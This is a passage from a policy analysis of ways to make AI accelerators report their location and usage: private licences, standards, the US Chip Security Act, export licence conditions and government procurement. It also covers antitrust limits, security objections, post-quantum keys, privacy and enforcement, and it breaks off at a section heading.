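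| Use an independent laboratory and recipient | Biased test results and leaks of rivals' usage figures | The laboratory can still be slow, and whoever pays for it may gain influence |

Companies can also ask the authorities about a plan in advance. In the United States, the Justice Department will state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to sue. Avanci, which licenses wireless patents to carmakers, received a favourable letter in July 2020. The letter doesn't stop a rival from suing, and the department can change its mind. It gave the IEEE a favourable letter on its patent policy in 2015, then criticised the same policy five years later. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but its view doesn't bind the courts.

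The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some antitrust protection in the United States. A company that wins an antitrust case can normally recover three times its loss. But a standards body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting work owes only the actual loss. Courts must also apply the rule of reason to standards bodies' work on a standard, including testing against it.

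The act protects only the standards body, so Nvidia and AMD would still face triple damages for an illegal agreement they made as members. To qualify for that protection, the body needs open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal, which a small consortium run by its founders may lack. The act also doesn't apply to a single owner's licence.

Competitors have much more freedom to ask for a law than to impose a requirement by private agreement. American courts protect companies that jointly lobby the government, even if their aim is to burden a rival. AMD, Google and Nvidia could therefore jointly ask Congress to require every data-centre accelerator to report its location, but they would risk an antitrust case if they agreed privately to shut out makers whose chips didn't.

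The US government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. FEMA, the US emergency agency, used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies during the pandemic. The government would first have to determine that there is a threat to national defence, and then supervise the agreement. The antitrust defence covers only actions that follow the approved plan.

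A statutory mandate is the strongest protection, because a company can hardly break competition law by doing what another law requires. But the protection covers only what the statute requires. If Congress required chips to report their location and left the rest to industry, chipmakers could still break competition law through how they wrote the standard or what they agreed to pay for patents. EU courts likewise excuse a company only when the law left it no choice, so a statute that permits several ways of reporting wouldn't excuse an agreement to allow only one.

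## Answering the security objections

Objections about flaws apply to any reporting feature, whoever runs it, and mostly need engineering answers. Objections about foreign control and trade secrets depend on who can change the feature and who receives the reports, so a drafter can answer them partly through the terms of the licence. Suppose a bank buys accelerators with the feature, sends them location challenges from its own servers and keeps all the reports. A flaw in the feature could still let an attacker in, and every other chip of the same model would have the same flaw, but the bank would have no foreign government to fear and no rival would see its usage figures.

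### A new way in for attackers

Critics usually cite the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993, as a warning. It encrypted phone calls but let police with a warrant decrypt them. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data that police could combine with the two halves to recover the key for that call. The chip at the other end checked the block and would not work if the check failed.

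In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that this check relied on a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A caller could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call would then go through encrypted, and the block would be useless to the police.

Nvidia's August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* presents Clipper as proof that built-in government access creates weaknesses for attackers. The flaw Blaze found was narrower, since it let callers evade police eavesdropping but didn't let strangers listen in. The stored keys would have been a tempting target if many people had bought Clipper phones, but few did. Clipper is therefore better evidence that built-in access can fail to work than that it endangers users.

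The Athens phone tapping of 2004–05 shows the danger to users more clearly. Vodafone Greece's switches, made by Ericsson, came with software for court-ordered wiretaps, but Vodafone hadn't bought the management system that normally controls the taps and logs them. Intruders secretly installed a program on the switches that used the wiretap software to copy the calls of about 100 people, including the Greek prime minister, to prepaid mobile phones. This went on for months, until a fault in the program stopped some text messages from arriving and Ericsson investigated.

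More recently, a group of Chinese state hackers that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecoms companies. In November 2024 US agencies said the hackers had stolen call records and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. According to government advisories, the hackers exploited known flaws in routers and similar equipment, so they probably didn't get in through the wiretap systems. But those systems held information worth stealing, including clues about whom the United States was watching.

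A reporting feature is less dangerous than a wiretap because it doesn't handle anyone's messages or models. Someone who broke into the recipient's computers would learn where accelerators are and how heavily they are used. The greater danger is on the chip itself, where the firmware has to read challenges from outside. If it mishandles a malformed one, an attacker might take control of the root of trust and install forged firmware.

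The specification can reduce this danger by allowing only one kind of incoming message, of fixed length, and by separating the code that reads it from the code that uses the keys. Athens also suggests the chip should log every challenge it answers, in a form the owner can read but not alter. The log would cost very little, but a smuggler could use it to see when someone was checking.

Code this small is a good candidate for a machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies that the firmware does what its specification requires for every possible input. A 2009 proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. With AI tools, such proofs now take much less work. The maker still has to update the proof whenever it changes the firmware, and the proof can't rule out a flaw in the circuits or a mistake in the specification.

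### Reporting without a remote switch

In its statement, Nvidia mainly objects to kill switches. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and argues that chips need several layers of protection rather than a single control that an attacker could take over. It approves of optional monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent.

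The example condition has no kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location pings aren't a backdoor, because a backdoor is hidden and the pings would use documented software and existing secure channels. It also quotes bill text saying that the Act doesn't require a kill switch or geofencing. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that software experts have said Nvidia could add location checks without making its chips less secure. The Semiconductor Industry Association has raised a separate objection about feasibility, calling tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes.

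User consent is harder to reconcile with the licence condition, because a smuggler is also a user and could withhold consent. An owner who wants to cheat could also falsify the reports if owners can rewrite the software that produces them. But if owners can't stop the reports, the feature is closer to what Nvidia condemned.

A workable compromise is to let the owner turn reporting off without stopping the chip, but prevent the owner from forging reports. The recipient would investigate a chip that stopped reporting, but nobody could shut down the owner's data centre in response. The drawback is that a smuggled chip keeps working until someone finds it, and inspections are expensive.

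Even without a kill switch, a maker can't easily guarantee that nobody could disable its chips. Whoever can sign a chip's firmware can sign an update that disables the chip, whether or not it has a reporting feature. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that it was unclear whether Nvidia could remotely disable a chip in a prohibited region. A chip could be designed to install updates only after its owner approves them. Owners could then also refuse security fixes, although each report would show the chip's firmware version.

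### One flaw in millions of chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of why features built into chips are hard to trust. Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, it describes six "layers" that governments could use to check compliance with an AI agreement. One is the chip's own security features. Two use separate devices, namely network taps and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

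The chip's own features give the clearest view of what it is doing because they can record the code and data directly, while the other methods must infer it. But Baker and colleagues conclude that the features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust.

Some weaknesses in chip security come from industry habits that could change. Chip companies rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their designs, and they have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's roots of trust and related security features. Researchers with physical access to commercial secure hardware have also defeated its protections.

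Other problems are harder to remove. The people relying on a report may not trust the companies that designed and manufactured the chip, or the operator who controls the building that houses it. Flaws in the circuits usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

However, these objections set a demanding standard because they concern what would work against a government determined to hide violations. A smuggler with a few hundred chips is a weaker opponent, and Baker and colleagues accept that existing features might be secure enough. The $120 billion estimate also applies only if every flawed chip has to be taken out of use. An owner could keep using an accelerator with a broken reporting feature for its ordinary work while the recipient of its reports relied on inspections.

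One mistake in the code of a security chip can affect many devices. In 2017 researchers found that the code the German company Infineon used in its chips to generate certain keys produced weak ones. The code had passed formal security certification, and it was in many laptops' TPMs and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Estonia suspended the affected certificates and let people update their cards to use a different kind of key, so it didn't have to replace all the cards. Under the example condition each accelerator would generate its own key, so the laboratory has to test how the chip generates keys as well as whether it signs correctly.

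The draft licence lets makers choose their own designs, which makes it less likely that one flaw will affect the whole industry. But outside experts have less time to examine each design than they would if makers shared an open one such as Caliptra. The drafter could encourage at least two independent designs, though this would mean paying for two sets of reviews and tests.

Baker and colleagues suggest avoiding many of these problems by putting verification in separate devices. A network tap could record a sample of the data passing between chips, and an analyst could check whether it matched the work the owner had declared. Designers could make such a device simple and secure without slowing the accelerator. The device would also be much cheaper to replace. If each one cost $100, replacing 4 million would cost $400 million in hardware.

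Someone still has to install the devices and protect them from tampering, and Baker and colleagues list network traffic analysis among the unsolved problems. A separate device also shifts much of the work from the chip designer to the server maker or data centre operator, who may not have signed a licence. Nvidia's bridge chiplet is a possible compromise. A supplier could design and test it independently, but it sits in the same package as the accelerator, so replacing it later would be difficult.

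### Keys that need replacing

A signed report is only as trustworthy as the cryptography behind its signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards NIST adopted to resist future quantum computers. They didn't name the affected algorithms, so a chip maker can't tell from the announcement whether its own keys are at risk.

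The NSA (2026) has warned operators of US national security systems that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Operators who buy hardware without quantum-resistant protection could therefore have to replace it later at great cost. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The rule doesn't cover ordinary commercial accelerators, but they also rely on firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust.

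A reporting accelerator depends on signatures in three places:

| Where the signature is used | What an attacker could do if the method failed | How to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Checking firmware when the chip starts | Install forged firmware, possibly including a false meter | Build a quantum-resistant method into the permanent start-up code |
| Signing reports | Forge reports in the chip's name | Give the chip a second key that uses a different method |
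| Certifying that a chip is genuine | Create certificates for chips that don't exist | Have the maker issue certificates under both methods |

The start-up check is the most urgent because its code may be stored in memory that nobody can alter. Stern (2026), in conference slides from March, similarly advises making all new hardware upgradable to quantum-resistant methods, and says this probably requires a quantum-resistant signature for the root of trust.

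A chip needs a second reporting key before its first signature method fails. If the key were added afterwards, the chip would have to sign it with the old key, and an attacker who could forge the old signature could introduce a fake key in the same way.

Systems that use a post-quantum standard still need a backup method. Anthropic found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack requires far too much computing power to break them at present, but the group expects it to improve. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace a method quickly.

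The replacement methods need more memory and computing power, and the maker has to allow for this before anyone knows exactly what the next method will require. A common older signature takes 64 bytes, while one under the strongest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature standard takes 4,627. The extra size hardly matters for a monthly usage report, but slower signing would make location checks less precise. If signing took 5 milliseconds instead of 1, the check would have to allow for another 400 km between the chip and the landmark.

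The chip could avoid most of this delay by committing to a secret number before the test. It would answer the timed challenge with a short code computed from that number, then reveal the number and sign the whole exchange afterwards. The draft licence requires a signed reply within 1 millisecond, so Schedule A would need to apply that limit to the short code instead.

### Buyers who suspect a foreign government

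In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, which the company had designed to comply with export controls. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. According to TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature.

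When China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips, the company denied that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty. The following week, Nvidia published its "no backdoors" statement in English and Chinese. The statement also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for hardware-level tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

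China also had commercial reasons to be suspicious. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes the government pressing Chinese AI companies to buy domestic chips. A foreign government may therefore distrust a chip even if it has no reporting feature. But the example condition would make part of China's accusation true, because the chips would report their location to someone outside the country.

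Lost sales in China may cost makers little where export rules already block their best chips. Losing buyers elsewhere could cost much more than building the feature. A maker that lost one customer for 20,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would give up $600 million in revenue, compared with the assumed cost of $20 million a year to meet the example condition.

Foreign buyers would need evidence they could check for themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that all sides examine, followed by physical inspection of a random sample. Suppose 1 percent of devices contained a hidden extra circuit. If inspectors took apart 300 devices at random and could recognise the circuit, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The sample would cost $30,000 if each device cost $100, but $9 million if inspectors had to destroy accelerators that cost $30,000 each.

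Examining a whole accelerator would also be much harder, because it contains tens of billions of transistors. Publishing a design doesn't prove that the manufactured chip matches it, and Baker and colleagues list checking for a match as another unsolved problem.

Several parties can also share control over the feature. *Memo* (2024), an early proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, suggests that they jointly sign the firmware that sets a chip's rules. For the example condition, five organisations in different countries could each hold a signing key, and any change to the reporting firmware would need approval from three of them. An attacker or government would then have to obtain three keys to change the firmware, and the remaining holders could still approve updates if two were unavailable.

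The choice of organisations matters as much as their number. The US government divided Clipper's keys between two agencies, but both belonged to the executive branch, so the division would have done little to reassure a foreign buyer. Giving rival governments a veto would be more reassuring, but either could then block an urgent security fix. The draft licence gives makers 90 days to correct flaws, so the organisations would need a much faster emergency procedure.

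The licence could also require the same signed report to go to two recipients, one of them in the buyer's country. Each could check whether the other was ignoring a suspicious chip, but two organisations would then hold information that a thief might want. Chinese data law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without approval, so a Chinese data centre might be unable to comply with the licence if the reports went to such an agency.

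### Trade secrets and customers' work

Usage reports can reveal a company's plans even if they contain none of its code or data. In the earlier example of a 29-day training run on 100,000 chips, hourly reports would show when heavy use started and stopped. A competitor who saw them could estimate the size of the run and guess when the new model would be ready. The ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit operations might also reveal something about the developer's training methods.

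The simplest protection is to collect less data. A monthly total would hide most of the timing. A chip could instead report only whether it had performed fewer than 10²⁰ operations that month, about a tenth of what each chip did in the training run. If all 100,000 chips reported that they were below that limit, the owner's total would be below 10²⁵, and nobody would need to know the exact amount. But these reports would give very little information about a busy data centre whose chips all exceed the limit.

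Cloud companies also have to protect their customers. If one customer rents a group of accelerators for a month, the group's total is a record of that customer's work. The cloud company could keep the customer's name and disclose it only if the total crossed an agreed threshold. To catch a customer that split its work among several clouds, the recipient would need a way to match accounts without learning every customer's name.

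Location reports need similar limits. The recipient usually needs to know whether a chip is in a permitted country, but the raw delay measurements may narrow its position to a city or data centre. Landmark operators could delete the measurements once they have a yes-or-no answer, but then nobody could recheck a disputed result.

An owner might also fear that the reports secretly carry stolen data. Baker and colleagues propose physically limiting how much a monitoring device can send. If each of 100,000 accelerators sent a 4-kilobyte report once a month, the total would be 400 megabytes a month. Even if every byte carried stolen data, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 years. The limit protects small secrets much less well, since an encryption key may take only 32 bytes. Reports should therefore have a fixed format, and the owner should be able to read each one before it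 leaves the building.

*Memo* proposes reducing outside reporting much further. The chip would check its own work against agreed rules, removing the need for a central chip register, location tracking or human inspections. But the chip would also have to enforce those rules, and the proposal includes permanently disabling it if it detects tampering, possibly by burning it with nanothermite. Owners would keep more of their work private, but they would have to accept a much harsher version of the shutdown that Nvidia objects to.

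## Enforcing the condition, with and without government

When a chip maker breaks a private licence, normally only the owner of the licensed technology can enforce it, using its rights under the contract and its patents. A government can investigate and punish companies that never signed the licence, but only if a law covers the feature.

### What an owner can do about a breach

Enforcement under the draft licence starts with an audit. If 5 percent of a maker's accelerators lacked a working feature, an auditor who tested 60 random units would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty unit. At $30,000 each, the 60 units would cost $1.8 million, though the auditor could resell them afterwards.

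If the audit finds a breach, the owner can refuse to certify the maker's next model. The owner loses little by doing this, and it hurts a maker that is about to launch a product. But it does nothing about the chips already sold.

The owner can also withhold something the maker still needs. Nvidia could stop shipping the bridge chiplets that connect custom accelerators to NVLink, and the maker would run out within months. Arm has less to withhold, because a company with an architecture licence already has the specification and designs its own cores, though Arm could refuse to license the next version of the specification. Neither owner should withhold security fixes, since that would mostly punish the data centres that bought the chips.

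Damages and termination are the last remedies, and both are slow. Arm's first case against Qualcomm took more than two years to reach a jury, longer than Nvidia now takes to replace a generation of accelerators. Ending a whole architecture licence would also stop the maker from designing phone and laptop processors unrelated to AI. The draft avoids this by licensing accelerators only if they pass the test, while the rest of the licence stays in force.

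### Why an owner may not want to enforce

Suppose a maker pays the owner $150 million a year in royalties and ships 200,000 accelerators without the feature. It owes $100 a chip, or $20 million, which goes to a testing fund under the draft. The owner gains nothing from winning, pays its own lawyers and risks losing the customer. It would probably settle for a promise that the next model will comply. Arm would be especially tempted to settle, because five customers supply more than half its revenue.

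An owner that sells competing chips has a different temptation, which is to pursue a rival for a small fault and overlook a larger one at a company that buys its other products. Both problems come from letting the owner decide when to act.

The licence can take away some of that choice by letting the recipient of the reports sue, as film companies can under the HDCP licence. It can also use the $100 rebate described earlier. The owner holds that money until the chip passes the test, so it doesn't have to sue anyone. Because the owner would profit from every failed test, the laboratory has to be independent.

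Licence terms don't bind a smuggler who buys accelerators from a reseller and has no contract with the owner. The owner can't search a warehouse, make a shipping company hand over its records or seize a server at a port.

Governments can do all of these, and their penalties are much larger. Under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. For 1,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, the maximum fine is $60 million. Under the draft licence, the maker would owe $100,000 for leaving the feature out of the same chips. People who deliberately break the export law can also go to prison for up to 20 years.

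### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would extend those penalties to exported chips that lack a required security mechanism. Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version.

The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Licensed exporters would have to report promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Within a year, the department would also study further features, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. If it found any of them appropriate, it would have to require them within another two years.

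That study would have covered the usage reports in the example condition and something close to a kill switch. Huizenga drafted an amendment to add the Act to that year's defence bill, but it didn't become law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote. Huizenga said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback.

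The revised bill replaced compulsory location verification with a menu. The Commerce Department could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the data centre
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks that use pings from a trusted server
- other methods that the department finds convincing

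*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated 28 June and written for the House's annual defence bill, keeps the same options and spells out the second. Under it, the company making the statement must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Amazon could probably meet this requirement for its own data centres abroad without adding anything to the chips.

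The three versions differ most in their deadlines and in how much they leave to the Commerce Department:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | Any approved mechanism, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Any approved mechanism, in line with the department's own recommendations |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
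| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Compulsory within one year | Optional |
| Stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if the department finds them appropriate, within three years | Optional, within four years | Optional, within four years |

Rehman argues that the deadlines are far too long and attributes them to industry pressure. The department could move faster than they require. If the June text became law on 20 December 2026, the department's report to Congress would be due by mid-July 2027, its proposed rule by mid-September and its final rule in December. A requirement for stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030.

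The June text also limits what the department can require. It says the Act doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It exempts chips in the United States, CPUs, network switches and companies that only manufacture other firms' designs. It also drops workload verification from the list of features to study.

An accelerator maker could therefore comply with the Act and still fail to meet the example condition. It could use audits instead of signed reports, omit the usage meter and leave every chip in American data centres unmonitored. Such a statute would help a licence condition mainly by giving makers a reason to build the ping option, which needs the same keys and firmware.

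One provision requires the department to explain how its rules apply in countries whose laws require data to stay in the country, and lets it use different mechanisms in different regions. Licensors acting alone would find it hard to answer the objection that their conditions conflict with such laws. Under this provision, a Chinese or Indian data centre might keep its raw records and send only a yes-or-no result, or accept inspections.

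### Could chip makers comply?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip makers' trade group, opposed the Act three weeks before the committee vote. Its chief executive, John Neuffer, said in a statement (SIA, 2026) that members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing such features into law could weaken foreign customers' trust in American chips.

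Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, took a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

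Foster's account alone would be weak evidence, because he wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia has since said it will require foreign neoclouds to install Fleet Intelligence, which suggests it thinks location checks can work.

The two statements also conflict less than they seem to. The association objected to the original text, which required location verification on every exported chip. The later versions accept audits and inventories, which companies already carry out. Nvidia might be able to build the feature for its own chips while a smaller member of the association could not, or could not within 180 days.

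Some of the industry's practical doubts remain. A data centre with no internet connection can't answer pings from a distant server, and nobody has run location checks on millions of chips whose owners are trying to defeat them. Industry groups had asked Congress to let NIST test the methods before making them compulsory. The June text partly meets this request by requiring an assessment of costs and feasibility before the rule. Senator Cotton's office conceded that "no tool is foolproof" in a March 2026 letter arguing for location verification.

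Some chip buyers and sellers disagree with the association. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter to congressional leaders from six companies that support the Act. The companies expect verification to bring faster export approvals and larger sales, because buyers and sellers could show that they were following the rules. A licensor would have to make the same commercial argument to its licensees.

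### The Act's status on 5 December 2026

The Chip Security Act isn't law. Congressional leaders have agreed to put it in the annual defence bill with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chip-making equipment. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, gave it on 3 December. Leaders expected to release the defence bill within days but hadn't published a final text by 5 December. Both chambers then have to pass it and the president has to sign it.

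The defence bill is a good vehicle because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. But a provision can still be dropped from it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip-export measure called the GAIN AI Act.

Nobody outside the negotiations can be sure which version of the Chip Security Act will emerge. A drafter who wants to link a licence to the Act should check whether the final text makes the department require pings or lets it accept audits instead, whether exporters have to report missing chips, and whether chips in the United States are still exempt.

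China objected as soon as the Senate moved to include the measures, denouncing them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Foster, by contrast, plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which owners would need a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would have to pass a check before it could connect. That would be closer to the renewable permits described earlier than to a reporting duty.

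### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet without moving any chips. The data centre's location reports would all be accurate, but they wouldn't show who was using the chips.

The Commerce Department addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The department's export-control office, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around shipment restrictions. Morrison Foerster explain that a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places.

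The same rule requires a licence for exports to Malaysia and four other countries. It makes an exception for qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or parent, but the exporter has to report shipments to them.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Under the rule, companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, and shipments already on their way when it took effect have until 21 December 2026 to arrive. The firm has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, and estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is about a million chips if each uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

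Chip reports can help enforce the remote-access rule, but only together with customer records. Suppose a cloud company in Singapore says that Chinese customers used 2 percent of its computing power last month. Signed usage reports could confirm how much work the chips did in total, but not the 2 percent unless each report also carried a customer code that an auditor could match to a real company. The example condition doesn't require such a code, so a drafter who wants the reports to help enforce this rule would have to add one to Schedule A from the start.

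### Making export approval depend on the feature

The Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export licence without a new law. For example, it could approve an order for Malaysia provided that every chip answers a location challenge each month. The five additional countries have greatly increased the number of shipments to which it could apply such a condition.

Since 2024, the department has let foreign data centres apply for advance approval to receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each order, if they accept security requirements and US inspections. Adding signed location reports to those requirements would be a small change.

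Buyers might gladly accept the feature. Suppose a customer orders 10,000 accelerators for $300 million, and the feature shortens the wait for approval by 60 days. If the seller's cost of capital is 8 percent a year, getting paid 60 days earlier is worth about $3.9 million, or almost $400 a chip, while the feature costs $10. The seller loses this saving if the department takes just as long to approve chips with the feature, so a promise of faster approval needs a deadline.

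The June version of the Chip Security Act would encourage this exchange by directing the department to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. CNAS made a similar recommendation in 2024.

A conditional licence could also strengthen a private one. If the Commerce Department accepted a certificate from the laboratory named in Arm's or Nvidia's licence, a maker that passed the test would get faster exports as well as the right to use the technology. The maker would then have a reason to keep the feature working after the test. Otherwise, the draft licence has to rely on damages to create that reason.

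Export approval doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States, and the government can quickly relax the conditions when a trade negotiation requires it. If officials write conditions separately for each shipment, they may also create dozens of slightly different reporting duties, which a published standard would prevent.

### What governments can demand as buyers

A government can refuse to buy accelerators without the feature. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star, a voluntary power-saving standard that the Environmental Protection Agency had introduced the year before. The government was then the world's largest computer buyer, so manufacturers had a strong reason to build power saving into their ordinary models.

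The US government has less buying power in the market for AI chips, where a few cloud companies buy most of the supply. But a small buyer can still influence a product if making a separate version is expensive. For example, the government might buy 40,000 of the two million accelerators that a maker sells in a year, for $1.2 billion. If adding the required safety circuits to all two million chips cost $20 million, and designing and testing a separate government model cost $50 million, the maker would include the circuits in every chip.

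Firmware can leave the meter and the location check inactive for commercial customers at almost no cost, so procurement could spread the hardware widely without producing many reports. The hardware would still be valuable, because an export rule or a new licence could later require an update that activates them, and the government wouldn't have to wait for another generation of chips.

Congress has used purchasing rules more aggressively. Since August 2020, federal agencies have been unable to contract with companies that use certain Huawei equipment, even outside government work. A similar rule for accelerators would affect Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the government, and through them a large part of the market. It would also be much more controversial than a rule about what agencies buy for themselves.

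Agencies that handle secrets would need on-site checks by cleared inspectors instead, as in the isolated data centres of the SL5 draft.

### Four routes compared

The table compares the four main ways to introduce the condition. Conditional export licences belong with the statute because both depend on export law, but the licences can start sooner.

| Route | Speed | Reach | Legal risk | Ease of exit |
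|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence alone | Two to four years, because it mostly affects new licences and new designs | Licensees of one technology, at home and abroad, but not the owner's chips unless it volunteers | High if a dominant owner exempts itself, moderate if it follows the same rule | Moderate. A maker can replace control cores in a generation or two, but a fast link takes longer |
| Standard alone | Three to five years, including the vote and test programme | Any maker that chooses to conform | Low if the clause is voluntary, high if members boycott other chips | Easy. A maker can ignore the clause or use an older version |
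| Statute with an industry standard | About a year for location, longer if companies and officials disagree about the standard | Exported accelerators in the current bill, potentially all of them | Low in the US for whatever the statute requires, higher in China | Hard for American makers, easier for foreign ones |
| Procurement | One to two years if existing chips can support the feature | Chips for agencies, and possibly for their contractors | Low | Easy, unless a separate government model is expensive |

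Of the four options, a statute with an industry standard does best on reach and exit, and only it can punish people outside the contract. Its weakness is timing, because it could run as late as CALEA did, and the current bill lets the Commerce Department choose audits without ever considering a standard for chips.

A licence alone does best for accelerators in American data centres and for usage reports, which the current bill does not cover. The estimate of its speed assumes that an owner wants to impose the condition, and no owner has shown any sign of wanting to.

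A standard is weak on its own, but each of the other routes can use the test it sets. Government procurement is the least contentious place to start, because a government that finds the meters unreliable can stop requiring them without having disrupted anyone else's trade.

### How much of the installed stock the condition covers

Even a condition that every maker accepts leaves out the chips that data centres already have. Three numbers give a rough estimate of its coverage:

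share of new chips under the condition × share of those that comply × share of the installed stock made since the condition began.

If the condition applies to 80 percent of new chips, 90 percent of those comply, and half the stock is new enough, it covers 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, or 36 percent of the stock. The figures are illustrative, and changing them shows which problems matter most:

| Case | New chips under the condition | Comply | Stock new enough | Stock covered |
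|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% |
| The owner rarely enforces | 80% | 60% | 50% | 24% |
| Redesigns or exemptions remove half the chips | 40% | 90% | 50% | 18% |
| The condition binds only makers of custom accelerators that use NVLink | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Most old chips have retired | 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% |

Perfect compliance would raise the starting estimate only to 40 percent. Waiting for old chips to go out of use raises it to 65 percent, so a drafter gains more from starting a year earlier than from getting the last few makers to comply.

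How long that takes depends on sales. If makers sell the same number of chips each year and chips last four years, half the stock is new after two years. If sales double every year and nobody retires any chips, half the stock is new after one year and three-quarters after two. Newer chips are also more powerful. If each has three times the computing power of an old one, the half of the stock made since the condition began supplies three-quarters of the computing power, and the condition covers 54 percent of that power.

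Firmware updates can let some older chips report too. If 40 percent of the older chips could run the location check, the share of the stock able to report would rise from 50 to 70 percent, and coverage would rise from 36 to about 50 percent. Updates can add identity and location reporting but not a protected usage meter, which needs new circuits.

These percentages measure coverage, not the chance of catching a smuggler. In a stock of ten million accelerators, 36 percent coverage leaves 6.4 million that send no reports, and someone who wants 10,000 chips for an illegal purpose will look among those. The condition makes non-reporting chips scarcer and probably more expensive as they age. It is more useful for checking large, lawful data centres, whose owners mostly buy new chips and have reasons to keep reporting.

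### Signs that the condition is failing

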